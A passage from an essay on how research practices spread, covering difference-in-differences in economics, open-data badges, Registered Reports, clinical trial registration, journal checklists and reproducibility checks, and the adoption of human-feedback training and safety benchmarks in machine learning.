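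These are correlations, adjusted only for the year of the paper. Economists at famous universities may use the designs more and also publish better for other reasons. The figures also average over four decades, so they can't show whether the reward existed when the first economists switched.

Currie and colleagues found mentions of the designs in about 35% of leading-journal papers, compared with over 40% of working papers. If leading journals had strongly favored the designs, the designs should also have been more common in the journals. Part of the gap is due to delay, since a paper published in 2019 may have circulated years earlier. Despite the same delay, more than 70% of leading-journal papers discussed the mechanism behind an effect, compared with about 60% of working papers, which suggests that editors either chose such papers or asked authors to add the discussion.

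An article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia also seems to contradict the publication story. It ranked 281,102 papers by how many recently coined phrases they used. Papers with the newest vocabulary got more than twice the citations of traditional ones, but were 50% less likely to appear in a top journal than traditional papers with the same number of citations. However, appearing in a top journal itself brings citations, so a paper that reached the same total from a lesser journal probably had something else in its favour, such as a fashionable subject. The new phrases also include topics like "COVID crisis", so the result is weak evidence about research designs.

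The timing is a bigger problem for the publication explanation. Clancy cites evidence that papers analysing data received fewer citations than other economics papers until the mid-1990s, when difference-in-differences was already spreading. The first adopters may still have done better than colleagues who analysed data with older methods. The Nobel prize that David Card, Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens received for this work in 2021 came too late to explain its spread. Social Science Space's *2021 Nobels in Economics a Victory in the Credibility Revolution* (2021) called the prize the culmination of a change that had begun more than thirty years before.

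Economists' response to another reform is better evidence that private benefit mattered. In 2012 the American Economic Association voted to create a registry where researchers could post their analysis plans in advance. Mentions of such plans rose sharply from almost nothing, but they still appeared in fewer than 2.5% of papers by the end of Currie and colleagues' data. Economists took up natural experiments, which can make their results more convincing, much more widely than these plans, which mostly limit what they can report. The comparison is a little unfair because the registry was new and suits randomised trials better than studies of existing data.

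### Teaching, software and data

Undergraduate teaching is a poor explanation for economists' shift toward research design. Angrist and Pischke (2017), in *Undergraduate Econometrics Instruction*, complained that courses still concentrated on abstract statistical models and gave little attention to research design, which had been central to published work for years. Doctoral students could still have learned the designs from supervisors and papers.

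There is some evidence that software helped difference-in-differences spread, but it mostly concerns a related change, the growing use of graphs. Currie and colleagues found that economists began to use many more graphs in the 1990s, and attributed this to programs such as Stata that made graphs easy to draw. Easier graphing would have helped difference-in-differences, since a graph of two lines diverging after a new law is persuasive. But the basic calculation is three subtractions, and economists could run it on any statistical program they already had.

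Better data explains more of the spread of these methods. From the mid-1990s, economists gained access to huge administrative datasets, such as tax and school records, and by 2018 about 30% of the working papers mentioned them. Some research designs, such as bunching, are nearly impossible without such data. Researchers using bunching look for an unusual number of people just below a threshold, such as the income at which a higher tax rate begins. The use of bunching and event studies, which track an outcome before and after an event, grew very rapidly in the same decade that administrative data became common. But the use of difference-in-differences began growing several years before the use of administrative data did, so new data can't have started the spread of these methods, though they probably sustained it.

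Data and publication rewards do not fully explain the pattern. Synthetic control builds an artificial comparison group from a weighted mix of untreated places. Goldsmith-Pinkham found that its use stopped growing after 2020, even though its properties are very similar to those of difference-in-differences. He also found a wide gap between the techniques that specialists develop in the *Journal of Econometrics* and the ones applied researchers use. In finance, difference-in-differences alone accounted for most of the growth. Researchers could apply it to many questions and explain it easily, which seems to have mattered more than its technical merits.

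Ease of adoption also helps explain why macroeconomics lagged. A central bank sets one interest rate for a whole country, leaving no unaffected region for comparison. A macroeconomist who wanted the publication reward might therefore have had no way to earn it.

### An audience outside the field

None of this explains how the designs survived when few economists used them. Clancy works through a model by George Akerlof and Pascal Michaillat in which older researchers decide whether younger ones get permanent jobs. Without bias, they would promote 50% of those using a new method and 30% of those using the old one. But in the model they favor candidates who use their own method, raising those candidates' chances by 30% and cutting the others' by 30%.

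Let *x* be the share of judges who use the new method. A young researcher's chance of promotion is then:

New method: 0.35(1 − *x*) + 0.65*x*

Old method: 0.39(1 − *x*) + 0.21*x*

Users of the new and old methods do equally well on average when about 8.3% of judges use the new one. If only 5% of judges use it, its users do worse on average and the method dies out over the generations, even though it is better and the judges are only moderately biased. If 10% use it, the new method spreads and replaces the old one.

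Cailin O'Connor and Paul Smaldino added judges from another field who already accept the new method. In the example, if outsiders make 10% of the decisions, the new method spreads from any starting point. An outsider has the same effect as a convert, so the outsiders alone exceed the threshold.

Clancy argues that government officials played this part in economics. Orley Ashenfelter, an early user of difference-in-differences, ran the evaluation office of the US Department of Labor in the 1970s. He later recalled that the method appealed to a Washington bureaucrat because it was transparent and needed little explanation. In 1985 he became editor of the *American Economic Review*, one of the five leading journals. *The Empirical Economist's Toolkit* (Panhans and Singleton, 2015) also lists the marketability of the new designs among the reasons for the change, along with a crisis of confidence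 in the older statistics.

Officials did not decide who got permanent jobs in economics departments, so their influence was less direct than in the model. The account also relies heavily on one man's career, and we can't test what would have happened in the 1980s without him. But it fits the timing better than an explanation based on journal rewards, because government demand came before the designs were common or well cited. Private benefit probably explains why economists kept adopting the designs once they were respectable, but outside demand better explains how they became respectable.

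### Badges for open data

If researchers adopt practices that benefit them, reformers could attach a benefit to a practice that lacks one. In January 2014 the journal *Psychological Science* began printing a small badge at the top of papers whose authors had put their data in a public repository. For *Badges to Acknowledge Open Practices* (2016), Kidwell, Lazarević and colleagues read all 2,478 empirical articles that *Psychological Science* and four other psychology journals published between 2012 and May 2015. The table gives the average share of articles that reported open data.

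| | Before badges | After badges |
|---|---|---|
| *Psychological Science* | 2.5% | 22.8% |
| Four journals without badges | 3.3% | 2.1% |

This is a difference-in-differences study, and the estimate is 20.3 − (−1.2), or 21.5 percentage points. The rise was also speeding up, reaching 39.4% in the first half of 2015. It was not just talk, either. All 46 articles with a data badge really did have data where they said, and 38 of them appeared to have everything needed to redo the analysis. At the journals without badges, only 15 of 37 articles that pointed to data on a website or in a repository had any there. (Whether the badged data reproduce the published results is a separate matter, which a later section takes up.)

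The parallel-trends assumption is doubtful here. *Psychological Science* introduced other reforms in the same month, including a requirement that authors disclose details such as excluded data and how they chose their sample size. Psychologists who already shared data may also have started sending more papers to the journal that gave them credit for it. In that case the badge would have moved open papers between journals without increasing data sharing. Nosek, whose centre promotes the badges, co-wrote the study.

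A randomised trial avoids these problems. *Did awarding badges increase data sharing in BMJ Open?* (Rowhani-Farid, Aldcroft and Barnett, 2020) randomly divided 160 papers under review at a medical journal into two groups of 80. Authors in both groups received an email about data sharing, and one group's email also offered a badge. After excluding rejected papers and others that did not qualify, the trial compared 57 papers offered a badge with 54 that were not. Authors shared data for two papers in each group.

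That result is uncertain because the trial was small. The researchers wanted 171 papers per group but recruited too slowly, and their 95% confidence interval runs from a tenfold reduction in the odds of sharing to a ninefold increase. A jump like the one at *Psychological Science* is still unlikely in this setting, because only 2 of the 57 papers in the badge group met the standard for sharing, which means the true rate among authors offered a badge was probably no higher than about 12%. But badges could still have doubled a very low rate.

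The two studies also tested different things. Researchers in the trial had finished their work before they were offered a badge, and many worked with patients, whose consent forms might not have allowed data sharing. Psychologists who wanted a badge had months or years to prepare, often with data that were easier to anonymize. They could also see badges on other people's papers. If badges work mainly by making sharing look normal, as Nosek assumes in his ladder, they will affect everyone who reads the journal, and privately emailing half its authors is a poor way to detect that effect. The trial is good evidence that a last-minute offer does little, but it doesn't show whether a journal-wide scheme works.

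Other evidence suggests that the effects of badges vary a lot. Rowhani-Farid and colleagues cite a study of the journal *Biostatistics* in which badges were associated with a rise of only 7.6% in data sharing and no change in code sharing. *The Evolution of Data Sharing Practices in the Psychological Literature* (Neve and Rousselet, 2025) followed the original psychology journals to the end of 2019. At *Psychological Science*, the share of papers with a data availability statement kept rising to nearly 100%. At *Clinical Psychological Science*, which introduced badges in 2016, the share only began to increase two years later. It did not change at journals with no policy on sharing.

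Neve and Rousselet also checked whether an outsider could obtain, understand and fully use the data. The rate jumped from nearly zero to about 50% after the journals introduced their policies, then stayed there while the number of statements kept increasing. Their follow-up included only about 75 new articles from each journal, so they could have missed a modest later improvement. But we would expect a plateau if badges persuade researchers whose data are easy to share without helping the others do the work. The follow-up also can't isolate the effect of badges, because editors and expectations may have changed over the five years.

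### Publication as the reward

A badge is a much weaker incentive than publication, which a Registered Report guarantees if the researchers carry out the study as agreed. A psychologist who gets a disappointing result then has no reason to hide it or search for a better one.

Registered Reports appear to change what gets published. In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the Registered Reports.

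Much of that gap could come from the choice of question. More than half of the Registered Reports were replications, which researchers often attempt because they doubt the original finding. Still, only about 50% of the reports testing something new supported their hypothesis. Researchers may also save their riskiest ideas for a format in which a negative result doesn't prevent publication. That would widen the gap even if the format made nobody more honest, although it is hard to believe that psychologists writing ordinary articles predict their results correctly 96% of the time.

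Researchers have been slow to adopt Registered Reports, even though the format guarantees publication. The journal *Cortex* introduced it in 2013, but Scheel and her colleagues could find only 71 reports in psychology by November 2018. By 2022 more than 300 journals across the sciences offered the format, yet only a quarter of the psychologists whom Pennington and colleagues surveyed had ever used it.

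The likely reason is that the guarantee requires authors to wait for reviewers before they can collect any data, which is hard for a doctoral student with three years of funding. The guarantee is also most useful to people who expect a null result. A researcher who is confident of a striking finding, or of being able to produce one, does better with an ordinary article. Badges have the same weakness on a smaller scale, since they appeal most to people who already found sharing easy.

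### Prizes and preregistration in machine learning

Machine learning has tried outside rewards too, though only in small experiments. In 2022, the Inverse Scaling Prize offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, because such tasks could reveal problems that will get worse as models grow. The judges awarded eleven prizes, all in the lowest tier. A contest like this can produce useful tests, but it gives researchers no reason to run safety evaluations on their next project.

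Workshops at the NeurIPS conference in 2020 and 2021 tried something close to Registered Reports, with reviewers accepting proposals before researchers ran their experiments. A workshop paper counts for much less in a machine learning career than a paper at the main conference, so the reward was smaller than in psychology. Cheating is also easier in machine learning. A psychologist who recruits 200 volunteers leaves some trace, but a machine learning researcher can often run an experiment overnight, see the result and then write a "plan" to match. A time stamp on the plan is therefore weak evidence that it came before the experiment, unless someone else controls the test data or the computers.

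### How human feedback became standard

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the safety technique that spread furthest in machine learning, needed no prizes to encourage adoption. It trains a model to produce what people prefer. Its modern form dates from June 2017, when Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They worried that engineers cannot write down exactly what they want, and that a powerful system would pursue a badly written goal anyway.

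In their experiments, people watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot or a video game and picked the better one. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict those choices by giving each clip a score. If clips A and B have scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the probability that a person prefers A is:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. The robot then practised whatever raised its predicted score. It learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. A backflip is easy to recognise but very hard to specify in code.

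OpenAI researchers applied the method to language models in 2019 and to summarising text in 2020. The commercial breakthrough was InstructGPT, which Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu and colleagues described in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). They started with GPT-3, which had learned to continue text from the internet and might respond to a question with more questions. Contractors first wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked several of its answers to the same request. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which they then used to train the language model further.

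People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, people preferred InstructGPT's answers about 85% of the time. The extra training used less than 2% of the computing that had gone into GPT-3, though OpenAI also had to pay about forty contractors. For a company selling access to a model, this was a large improvement in the product at a small added cost.

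Safety also improved, but less consistently. InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text. It produced about a quarter less toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but more when asked for toxic text, and it was no less biased on standard tests. This is partly because the contractors were told to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truth and harmlessness when they ranked answers for training.

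OpenAI made these models the default for its paying customers in January 2022 and released ChatGPT, trained in a similar way, that November. Anthropic published its own version of the method in April 2022, and Meta used it for Llama 2 in July 2023. Five years after the backflip experiment, human feedback was a normal part of building a chatbot. Customers were an outside audience that wanted the new method for their own purposes, as government officials had been in economics.

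Ouyang and colleagues worried that a large alignment tax would push users towards more capable but less aligned models. The alignment tax is the performance a model loses when developers train it to behave as people intend. Human feedback did make their model worse at some standard language tasks, and they reduced the loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training. For most customers, however, the aligned model was the better product.

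The episode fits the idea that private benefit drives adoption, but it doesn't show that safety research was necessary. Google had already trained models to follow instructions by imitating examples, without human rankings, and competition would have pushed companies towards some method of this kind. In 2023, Christiano defended the work against the charge that it had mainly sped up the industry. He thought companies would soon have found other ways to make their models useful, and that researchers needed a basic method that worked before they could study the cases where it fails. If he was right about the companies, the research did less harm than the charge implies, but it also deserves less credit.

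### Safety work or capability work?

If a safety practice spreads because it makes products better, companies may be getting better products without more safety. Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues raised a version of this concern in *Safetywashing* (2024), arguing that many supposed measures of safety mostly track how capable a model is, so a company can present gains in capability as progress on safety.

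The researchers collected the scores of dozens of language models on standard capability benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so the researchers could reduce each model's results to a single capability score, the weighted average that best captures the differences between models. This score accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

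The correlation with capability was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and for ETHICS, which tests moral judgement. Conversational tests that developers used as evidence of alignment also correlated closely with capability. Measures of social bias correlated with it much less. On WMDP, which tests knowledge useful for making weapons, the more capable models were more dangerous. Ren and colleagues concluded that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that don't improve as models grow, and should report how strongly any new benchmark correlates with capability.

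A safety benefit can be real even if it correlates highly with capability. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions misleads fewer people, whatever the reason. The correlation suggests that this benefit may come without special effort, since companies will build more capable models anyway. But it can't establish this, because the companies with the strongest models also tend to spend the most on safety training, so the method would attribute some of that training's effect to capability.

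A benchmark can have a low correlation with capability just because its scores are noisy. One that scored models by tossing a coin would have no correlation with capability and would pass the test. With less extreme noise, if the true correlation is 0.8 but only a quarter of the variation in a benchmark's scores reflects real differences between models, the observed correlation will be around 0.8 × √0.25, or 0.4. A developer who wanted to look serious about safety could therefore do so with a bad benchmark.

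The method also compares whole models, while the question about human feedback is what one technique adds. To answer that, researchers should train one copy of a model with the technique, leave another copy alone, and compare their safety and capability. The InstructGPT study came close to doing this, and its results were mixed. The technique brought large improvements where safety and customer satisfaction overlap, as with made-up facts, but little or none on bias, which few customers were paying to remove. This evidence suggests that human feedback was partly a safety practice, and that it improved safety most where doing so also helped sell the product.

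Many of the practices that matter most for safety don't also benefit the people who adopt them. Delaying a release, or paying another team to attack a result before publication, doesn't make a product more pleasant to use. Sharing code is more like difference-in-differences, because it brings the researcher users and citations. When a practice doesn't benefit the adopter, the evidence on badges suggests that a small reward will mostly attract researchers who find the practice easy, and that those who find it hard will need a larger reward, practical help or a requirement.

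## When do journal rules change what researchers do?

Journal editors can require practices that a badge can only encourage, because researchers need to publish. Some journal rules have changed behaviour within weeks, while others have had almost no effect. The fastest success was in medicine in 2005, when leading journals began refusing to publish clinical trials that had not been registered in advance.

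### How editors made trial registration routine

A 1997 US law already required sponsors to register trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening conditions, and the government had created ClinicalTrials.gov to list them. By May 2005 the registry had 13,153 entries, but most came from the government's own agencies.

In September 2004, amid public concern about drug risks that companies had not disclosed, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced a joint rule on registering clinical trials. Its members included the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA* and *The Lancet*. De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues (2005) explained the terms in *Is This Clinical Trial Fully Registered?*. Member journals would consider a trial that began recruiting on or after 1 July 2005 only if its investigators had registered it before the first patient enrolled. Trials already under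 way had until 13 September to register. The registry had to be non-profit, free to search and open to anyone who wanted to register a trial.

Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, counted the registry's entries before the 13 September deadline and again four weeks after it. The total rose by 73% to 22,714, largely because registrations spiked in the weeks around the deadline. The table includes only studies that tested a treatment or other intervention, not observational studies.

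| Who registered the trial | 20 May 2005 | 11 October 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | 8,688 | 9,796 |
| Companies | 2,064 | 4,734 |
| Universities, foundations and others | 273 | 4,825 |

The law can't explain this, because much of the growth came from trials it did not cover. It covered company trials only if they tested a drug under an application to the US drug regulator. Companies had registered 77 trials outside that category by May and 1,348 by October. In October, 59% of the universities, foundations and similar organisations using the registry were outside the United States.

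The registry kept growing after the deadline, even though some of the spike was a backlog of old trials that had to meet it. It had averaged about 50 new entries a week in its first five years. In *Clinical Trial Registration* (2007), Laine, Horton and their fellow editors reported more than 200 a week and a total of over 40,000. Registrations fell at a Japanese registry, however. *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR* reports 112 in September 2005 and then fewer than 40 a month until May 2008. This shows how much of a deadline's effect can be temporary, although it doesn't show that Japanese researchers stopped registering trials, because they could use ClinicalTrials.gov instead.

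By acting together, the journals avoided losing good papers to one another. If *The Lancet* alone had refused unregistered trials, researchers could have sent them to *JAMA* instead. This is the first-mover problem again, but here a dozen editors could solve it by agreeing on a date.

The requirement affected trials well beyond those journals because researchers had to register before enrolling the first patient. A company starting a trial doesn't know whether the result will be good enough for *The Lancet*, and by the time it knows, it is too late to register. Anyone who wanted the option of publishing in a leading journal therefore had to register at the start, including the many whose results would later appear in less prestigious journals or go unpublished. Scores of other journals then copied the rule.

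The rule was also easy to enforce. Researchers registered a trial by filling in a form on a free website, and editors could check the registry for it. The expected penalty for not registering was therefore high, because editors were almost certain to notice and the trial would lose its chance at the best journals.

Researchers and companies still objected that registration would be a burden and stifle competition. In response, the editors exempted the earliest safety trials and agreed to judge other preliminary studies case by case for two years. They extended the rule to early-stage trials only after registration had become common, starting with those that began enrolment in July 2008. Starting with a narrower rule probably gave opponents less to object to, though nobody tried starting with a broader one.

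### What companies left blank

The editors also wanted each entry to be informative. They adopted a list of 20 fields from a World Health Organization meeting and warned that they would treat entries with missing or meaningless fields as inadequate, but this part of the rule was less successful.

Some companies had been entering "investigational drug" instead of the drug's name, which made the entries useless to anyone searching for that drug. As of May 2005, Merck had done this for 120 of its 132 trials. De Angelis and colleagues publicly complained about the phrase that month, and by October only one of Merck's 184 entries lacked a specific name or serial number. Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline improved less, and their entries were still vague for 11% and 21% of their trials, respectively.

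The primary outcome is the main result that a trial sets out to measure, and registration cannot prevent selective reporting unless the entry states it. The editors required this field, but the registry's software let companies leave it blank, and they did so for 24% of the trials they registered between May and October. Pfizer filled it in for 221 of its 224 trials, and Novartis for 8 of its 239.

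Even a completed primary outcome field could contain little information. Zarin and colleagues examined 657 primary outcomes from the ten largest drug companies and found that 17% were vague, such as "tolerability". Only 31% gave both a specific measure and the time it would be taken. Editors could reject a trial with a vague entry when the paper was submitted, but that might be years later. The only check at the time of registration came from the registry, which didn't require the field to be filled in.

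The record therefore shows that companies registered many more trials, but disclosed less about them than the editors had asked for. We can't tell from it what share of all trials complied, because nobody knew how many trials went unregistered.

### A checklist that nobody checked

By contrast, reporting barely improved after many journals endorsed ARRIVE, a 2010 reporting guideline for animal research. The guideline asks authors to state such things as how they assigned animals to groups and whether the person measuring the results knew which group each animal was in.

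Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, tested whether journals could improve compliance by requiring authors to fill in the ARRIVE checklist. Between March and June 2015, they randomly divided 1,689 animal research manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE* into two groups. Authors in one group were told by email that their paper could not advance until they had completed the checklist and listed the page where they addressed each item. The other group went through the journal's normal process. None of the authors, editors or reviewers knew about the experiment.

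The journal accepted 672 of the papers. Trained readers, who did not know which group a paper came from, scored each one on the guideline's 38 items. No paper in either group satisfied all of them. The median paper satisfied 36.8% of the relevant items without the checklist and 39.5% with it. Reporting clearly improved on only one item, the animals' living conditions (such as food and lighting), which 52.1% of papers described properly without the checklist and 74.1% with it.

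The checklist may have had other, smaller benefits that the trial could not confirm. Hair and colleagues designed the trial to detect large changes, such as a rise from 30% to 50%, and applied a strict correction because they were testing so many items. Reporting was better in the checklist group on 29 of the 38 items and worse on 6, which hints at a small general improvement. With the checklist, 41.5% of papers stated whether the animals had been assigned at random, compared with 29.1% without it, although the researchers did not plan that comparison in advance or test it statistically. Even if these improvements were real, the typical paper still left out most of what the guideline asks for.

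Of the 332 accepted papers in the checklist group, 301 came with a completed checklist, and leaving out the other 31 made no real difference, so non-response was not the main problem. Nobody compared the completed checklists with the papers. The requirement was also weaker than the email implied, because authors who ignored two requests still went on to peer review.

Even with this weak version, papers in the checklist group spent a median of 9 days in the editorial office instead of 6, including time spent waiting for authors to reply. Checking each paper against its checklist would take longer. *PLOS ONE* was publishing about 5,000 animal studies a year, so if each check took an hour, the journal would need about three full-time staff. A large publisher could afford that, but each check would probably take more than an hour, because the checklist has 38 items and the trial's own trained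 readers had trouble agreeing on some of them.

### A checklist that editors enforced

In May 2013, *Nature* and its sister journals introduced their own checklist for the life sciences, which authors had to complete when they revised a paper. In Science Editor's *Three Approaches to Support Reproducible Research*, three of the publisher's staff wrote that reviewers could see the checklist and that editors monitored whether authors complied. They described the monitoring as resource-intensive and sometimes frustrating, but absolutely necessary.

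*Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research improve reporting?* (NPQIP Collaborative Group, 2019) compared papers published in *Nature* journals before and after the change with papers on similar topics in other journals. The main test was whether an animal study reported four things: random assignment, blinding (keeping the people who run the experiment or measure its results from knowing which animals got the treatment), how the researchers chose the sample size, and whether they excluded any animals. The share of papers that reported all four rose from 0% to 16.4% in the *Nature* journals and stayed below 1% in the others.

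The 16.4% figure counts only papers that addressed all four items, and the share addressing each item was higher. Of the later *Nature* papers, 68% addressed random assignment (compared with 12% elsewhere), 63% blinding (5% elsewhere), 64% sample size (3% elsewhere) and 31% exclusions (12% elsewhere).

Papers improved mostly by being more open about their methods rather than by using better ones. Authors could satisfy the checklist by stating that nobody had been blinded, and this was the most common way to comply. The share of papers reporting that the researchers had used blinding rose from 4% to 23%, and the share reporting a calculation of the sample size they needed rose from 2% to 15%. Readers benefit from knowing that a study was not blinded, but the disclosure doesn't change how the animals were treated or measured. This is partly unavoidable when authors first see a checklist after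 finishing the experiment, because it is then too late to randomise the mice.

Checking may not explain the difference between *Nature* and *PLOS ONE*, because their checklists also differed in other ways. The *Nature* checklist had about ten items, and authors completed it when publication in a very prestigious journal was within reach, so they had more to lose by annoying the editor. The comparison papers came from 198 journals, few of them similar to *Nature*, so prestigious journals in general might have been improving anyway.

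Two other studies make that last explanation less likely. *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research* compared *Nature* with *Cell*, which is about as prestigious and did not require a checklist. Reporting of random assignment, blinding and sample size improved at least three times as much at *Nature* as at *Cell*, though the study covered only 80 articles. *The Rigor and Transparency Index Quality Metric* scored papers automatically and found that *Nature*'s average rose by nearly two points over a few years. *PNAS*, another prestigious journal, had published reports calling for more rigour, but its average rose only from 3.33 to 3.42 between 2015 and 2019.

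Hair and colleagues cite an earlier randomised trial at a medical journal in which checking papers against reporting guidelines during peer review significantly improved the final versions. Together with the *PLOS ONE* result, this suggests that checking was responsible for a good part of *Nature*'s improvement. The cleanest test would be to repeat the *PLOS ONE* trial with a third group whose checklists someone reads.

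### A data rule with uneven enforcement

Researchers can also follow the visible part of a rule much better than the rest. On 1 March 2015, the psychology journal *Cognition* began requiring authors to publish their data in a reusable form before their article appeared. Hardwicke, Mathur and colleagues (2018), in *Data availability, reusability, and analytic reproducibility*, examined 591 articles submitted before or after that date.

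| | Submitted before the rule | Submitted after the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stated that data were available | 25% | 78% |
| Had data that seemed complete and usable | 6% | 49% |

This is a large improvement, and well above what was normal in psychology at the time. But the rule was mandatory, and 22% of the later articles had no data statement. The editors knew of no author who had asked for an exemption, so they had evidently let some papers through without noticing. When authors pointed to data, the files were sometimes incomplete or so badly labelled that an outsider couldn't tell what the columns meant.

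Hardwicke and colleagues then chose 35 articles with usable data and tried to recalculate some of the main results. They succeeded with 11 on their own and with another 11 after the original authors helped. In the remaining 13, at least one number was wrong by 10% or more, or they lacked the information to check it. None of the problems clearly overturned a paper's conclusions, and only about 5% of the 1,324 numbers they checked had large errors. The most common cause of the problems was an incomplete description of the analysis. The journal could have made this less common by asking for the analysis code as well as the data.

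The study also shows how misleading a simple before-and-after comparison can be. Going from 25% to 78% is a threefold increase, but data statements at *Cognition* were already becoming more common before the rule. To separate the two, the researchers fitted a model with different trends on either side of the date:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × time + *c* × after + *d* × (time × after)

Here *p* is the probability that an article has a data statement, time is measured from the date of the rule, and "after" is 1 for articles submitted under the rule and 0 for the rest. *b* measures the existing trend, *c* the jump when the rule began, and *d* any change in the trend afterwards. The estimated jump was 1.53-fold (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 1.90), and the trend became steeper afterwards.

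The estimate of 1.53 may understate the rule's whole effect, because authors may have needed time to adjust and the journal had announced the rule online more than three months early. It may also overstate the effect, because a new editor-in-chief arrived at the same time and the rule could have attracted psychologists who already shared their data. The researchers found no sign that the journal's regular authors had left, and it published more papers than before. These findings make it less likely that reluctant authors left in large numbers, but they don't rule out that the rule attracted authors who were already willing to share.

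### When the journal next door changes too

The case of *Psychological Science* is an even stronger reason for caution. In January 2014, alongside its badges and disclosure rules, the journal began to recommend confidence intervals, which show the range of effects compatible with the data. *The influence of journal submission guidelines on authors' reporting of statistics* (Giofrè, Cumming and colleagues, 2017) compared the journal's articles with those in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*, which did not change its instructions.

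| Share of articles reporting | *Psychological Science*, 2013 to 2015 | Comparison journal, 2013 to 2015 | Difference between the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence intervals | 28% to 70% | 26% to 52% | 16 points |
| How they chose the sample size | 5% to 43% | 7% to 48% | −3 points |
| Rules for excluding data | 12% to 65% | 32% to 46% | 39 points |
| Where to get the data | 3% to 39% | 1% to 2% | 35 points |

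The share of articles reporting confidence intervals rose by 42 percentage points at *Psychological Science*, which was 16 points more than the rise at the comparison journal. *Psychological Science* also made authors confirm that they had explained their sample size, but these explanations became just as common at a journal that had introduced no such requirement.

These differences could understate the effect of the guidelines. Many psychologists write for both journals, and someone who has learned to report confidence intervals for one will probably do so for the other. In that case the rule also changed papers in the other journal, which made the difference between the two smaller. But psychologists were also arguing about small samples and weak statistics in those years, and reviewers at all journals may have started asking for better reporting. We can't tell from the figures how much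 each explanation contributed.

The follow-up study, *The influence of journal submission guidelines on authors' reporting of statistics* (Giofrè, Boedker and colleagues, 2022), found that the comparison journal had also partly caught up on data availability. In 2020, 80% of articles in *Psychological Science* included information on how to get the data, compared with 55% in the comparison journal, which still had no badges. (Both figures include articles that only offered data on request.) Preregistration reached 45% in *Psychological Science* and 20% in the comparison journal. These are two of the field's best-known journals, so the figures are much higher than the 7% that Hardwicke's team found across psychology journals in 2022.

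The share of articles in *Psychological Science* that reported confidence intervals levelled off at about three-quarters. But only about 7% of the journal's articles in 2020 referred to an interval when interpreting the results, barely more than in 2015. The journal's guidelines had persuaded authors to report intervals, which an editor can see at a glance, without changing how they reasoned about their findings.

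### Economics learns to run the code

From 2005, the *American Economic Review* would publish a paper only if the data were "readily available to any researcher for purposes of replication". It was the first economics journal to adopt such a policy, according to Sukhtankar's *Replications in Development Economics*. Authors had to post their data and analysis code, and slides from the University of Mannheim say this version of the policy lasted until 2019. For most of that time, nobody at the journal routinely ran the code to check whether it produced the published tables.

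Economists who tried to reproduce published results often did not fully succeed. Hardwicke and colleagues report that Chang and Li had the data for 59 economics papers from various journals but could reproduce the key findings of only 22. A later project examined the *American Economic Journal: Applied Economics*, another American Economic Association journal with a data policy. Nearly a third of its articles relied on confidential or proprietary data, which the project could not use. Of the 162 attempts that were possible, 68 succeeded fully and another 69 partly.

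These results are better than those at the *Journal of Money, Credit, and Banking*, but they are poor for papers whose authors had supposedly supplied everything needed. An economist can upload files in good faith and still forget the script that merged two datasets. The omission is easy to miss on the economist's own computer, which already has all the files, but it becomes obvious when someone else tries to run the code.

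The American Economic Association appointed a data editor in 2018 to oversee compliance and reproducibility checks at all its journals. Its *Data and Code Availability Policy* (2019) requires authors to provide their data, programs and enough detail to permit replication before a journal accepts their paper. They must also provide the programs that turn raw data into the data for analysis, even when they cannot share the raw data.

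*Impacts of AEA data editing* shows that the AEA Data Editor's office has written 4,470 reports on about 2,791 manuscripts, or 1.6 per manuscript, each telling the authors what to fix. Most papers need no more than two rounds. This seems a modest burden on each author, but it requires a permanent office, which a small journal may not be able to afford. The figures don't include how many papers could be reproduced before and after the office was set up, so they don't show whether its work made papers more reproducible.

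Political science offers better evidence on that point. *Scaling Reproducibility* (2026) used AI to find each paper's files, rebuild the software it needed, run the code and compare the output with the published tables. In a sample of 384 studies from the three leading political science journals, the share that could be fully reproduced rose from 29.6% to 79.8% after the journals adopted a common transparency policy of compulsory archiving and verification by the journal.

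Most of the problem before the policy seems to have been missing files. When a usable set of files existed, 94.4% of papers were fully reproducible. This makes it hard to say how much of the improvement came from verification and how much from compulsory archiving, although verification is also a good way to make sure that the files exist. An earlier check at the *Quarterly Journal of Political Science*, which Hardwicke and colleagues describe, suggests that verification does more than secure the files, since only 4 of 24 submitted papers could be reproduced without help from the authors. Authors have a reason to fix such problems before publication because they still need the journal to publish their paper, but they may have less reason to respond when a reader finds a mistake years later.

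Automation could greatly reduce the work these checks take. In the *Nature* evaluation, 35 volunteers took 17 months to score fewer than 900 articles, which is far too slow for a journal that has to decide on papers every day. Running code is easier to automate than judging whether an experiment was properly blinded, so reproducibility is probably the first thing journals could check in every paper.

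### How much depends on checking?

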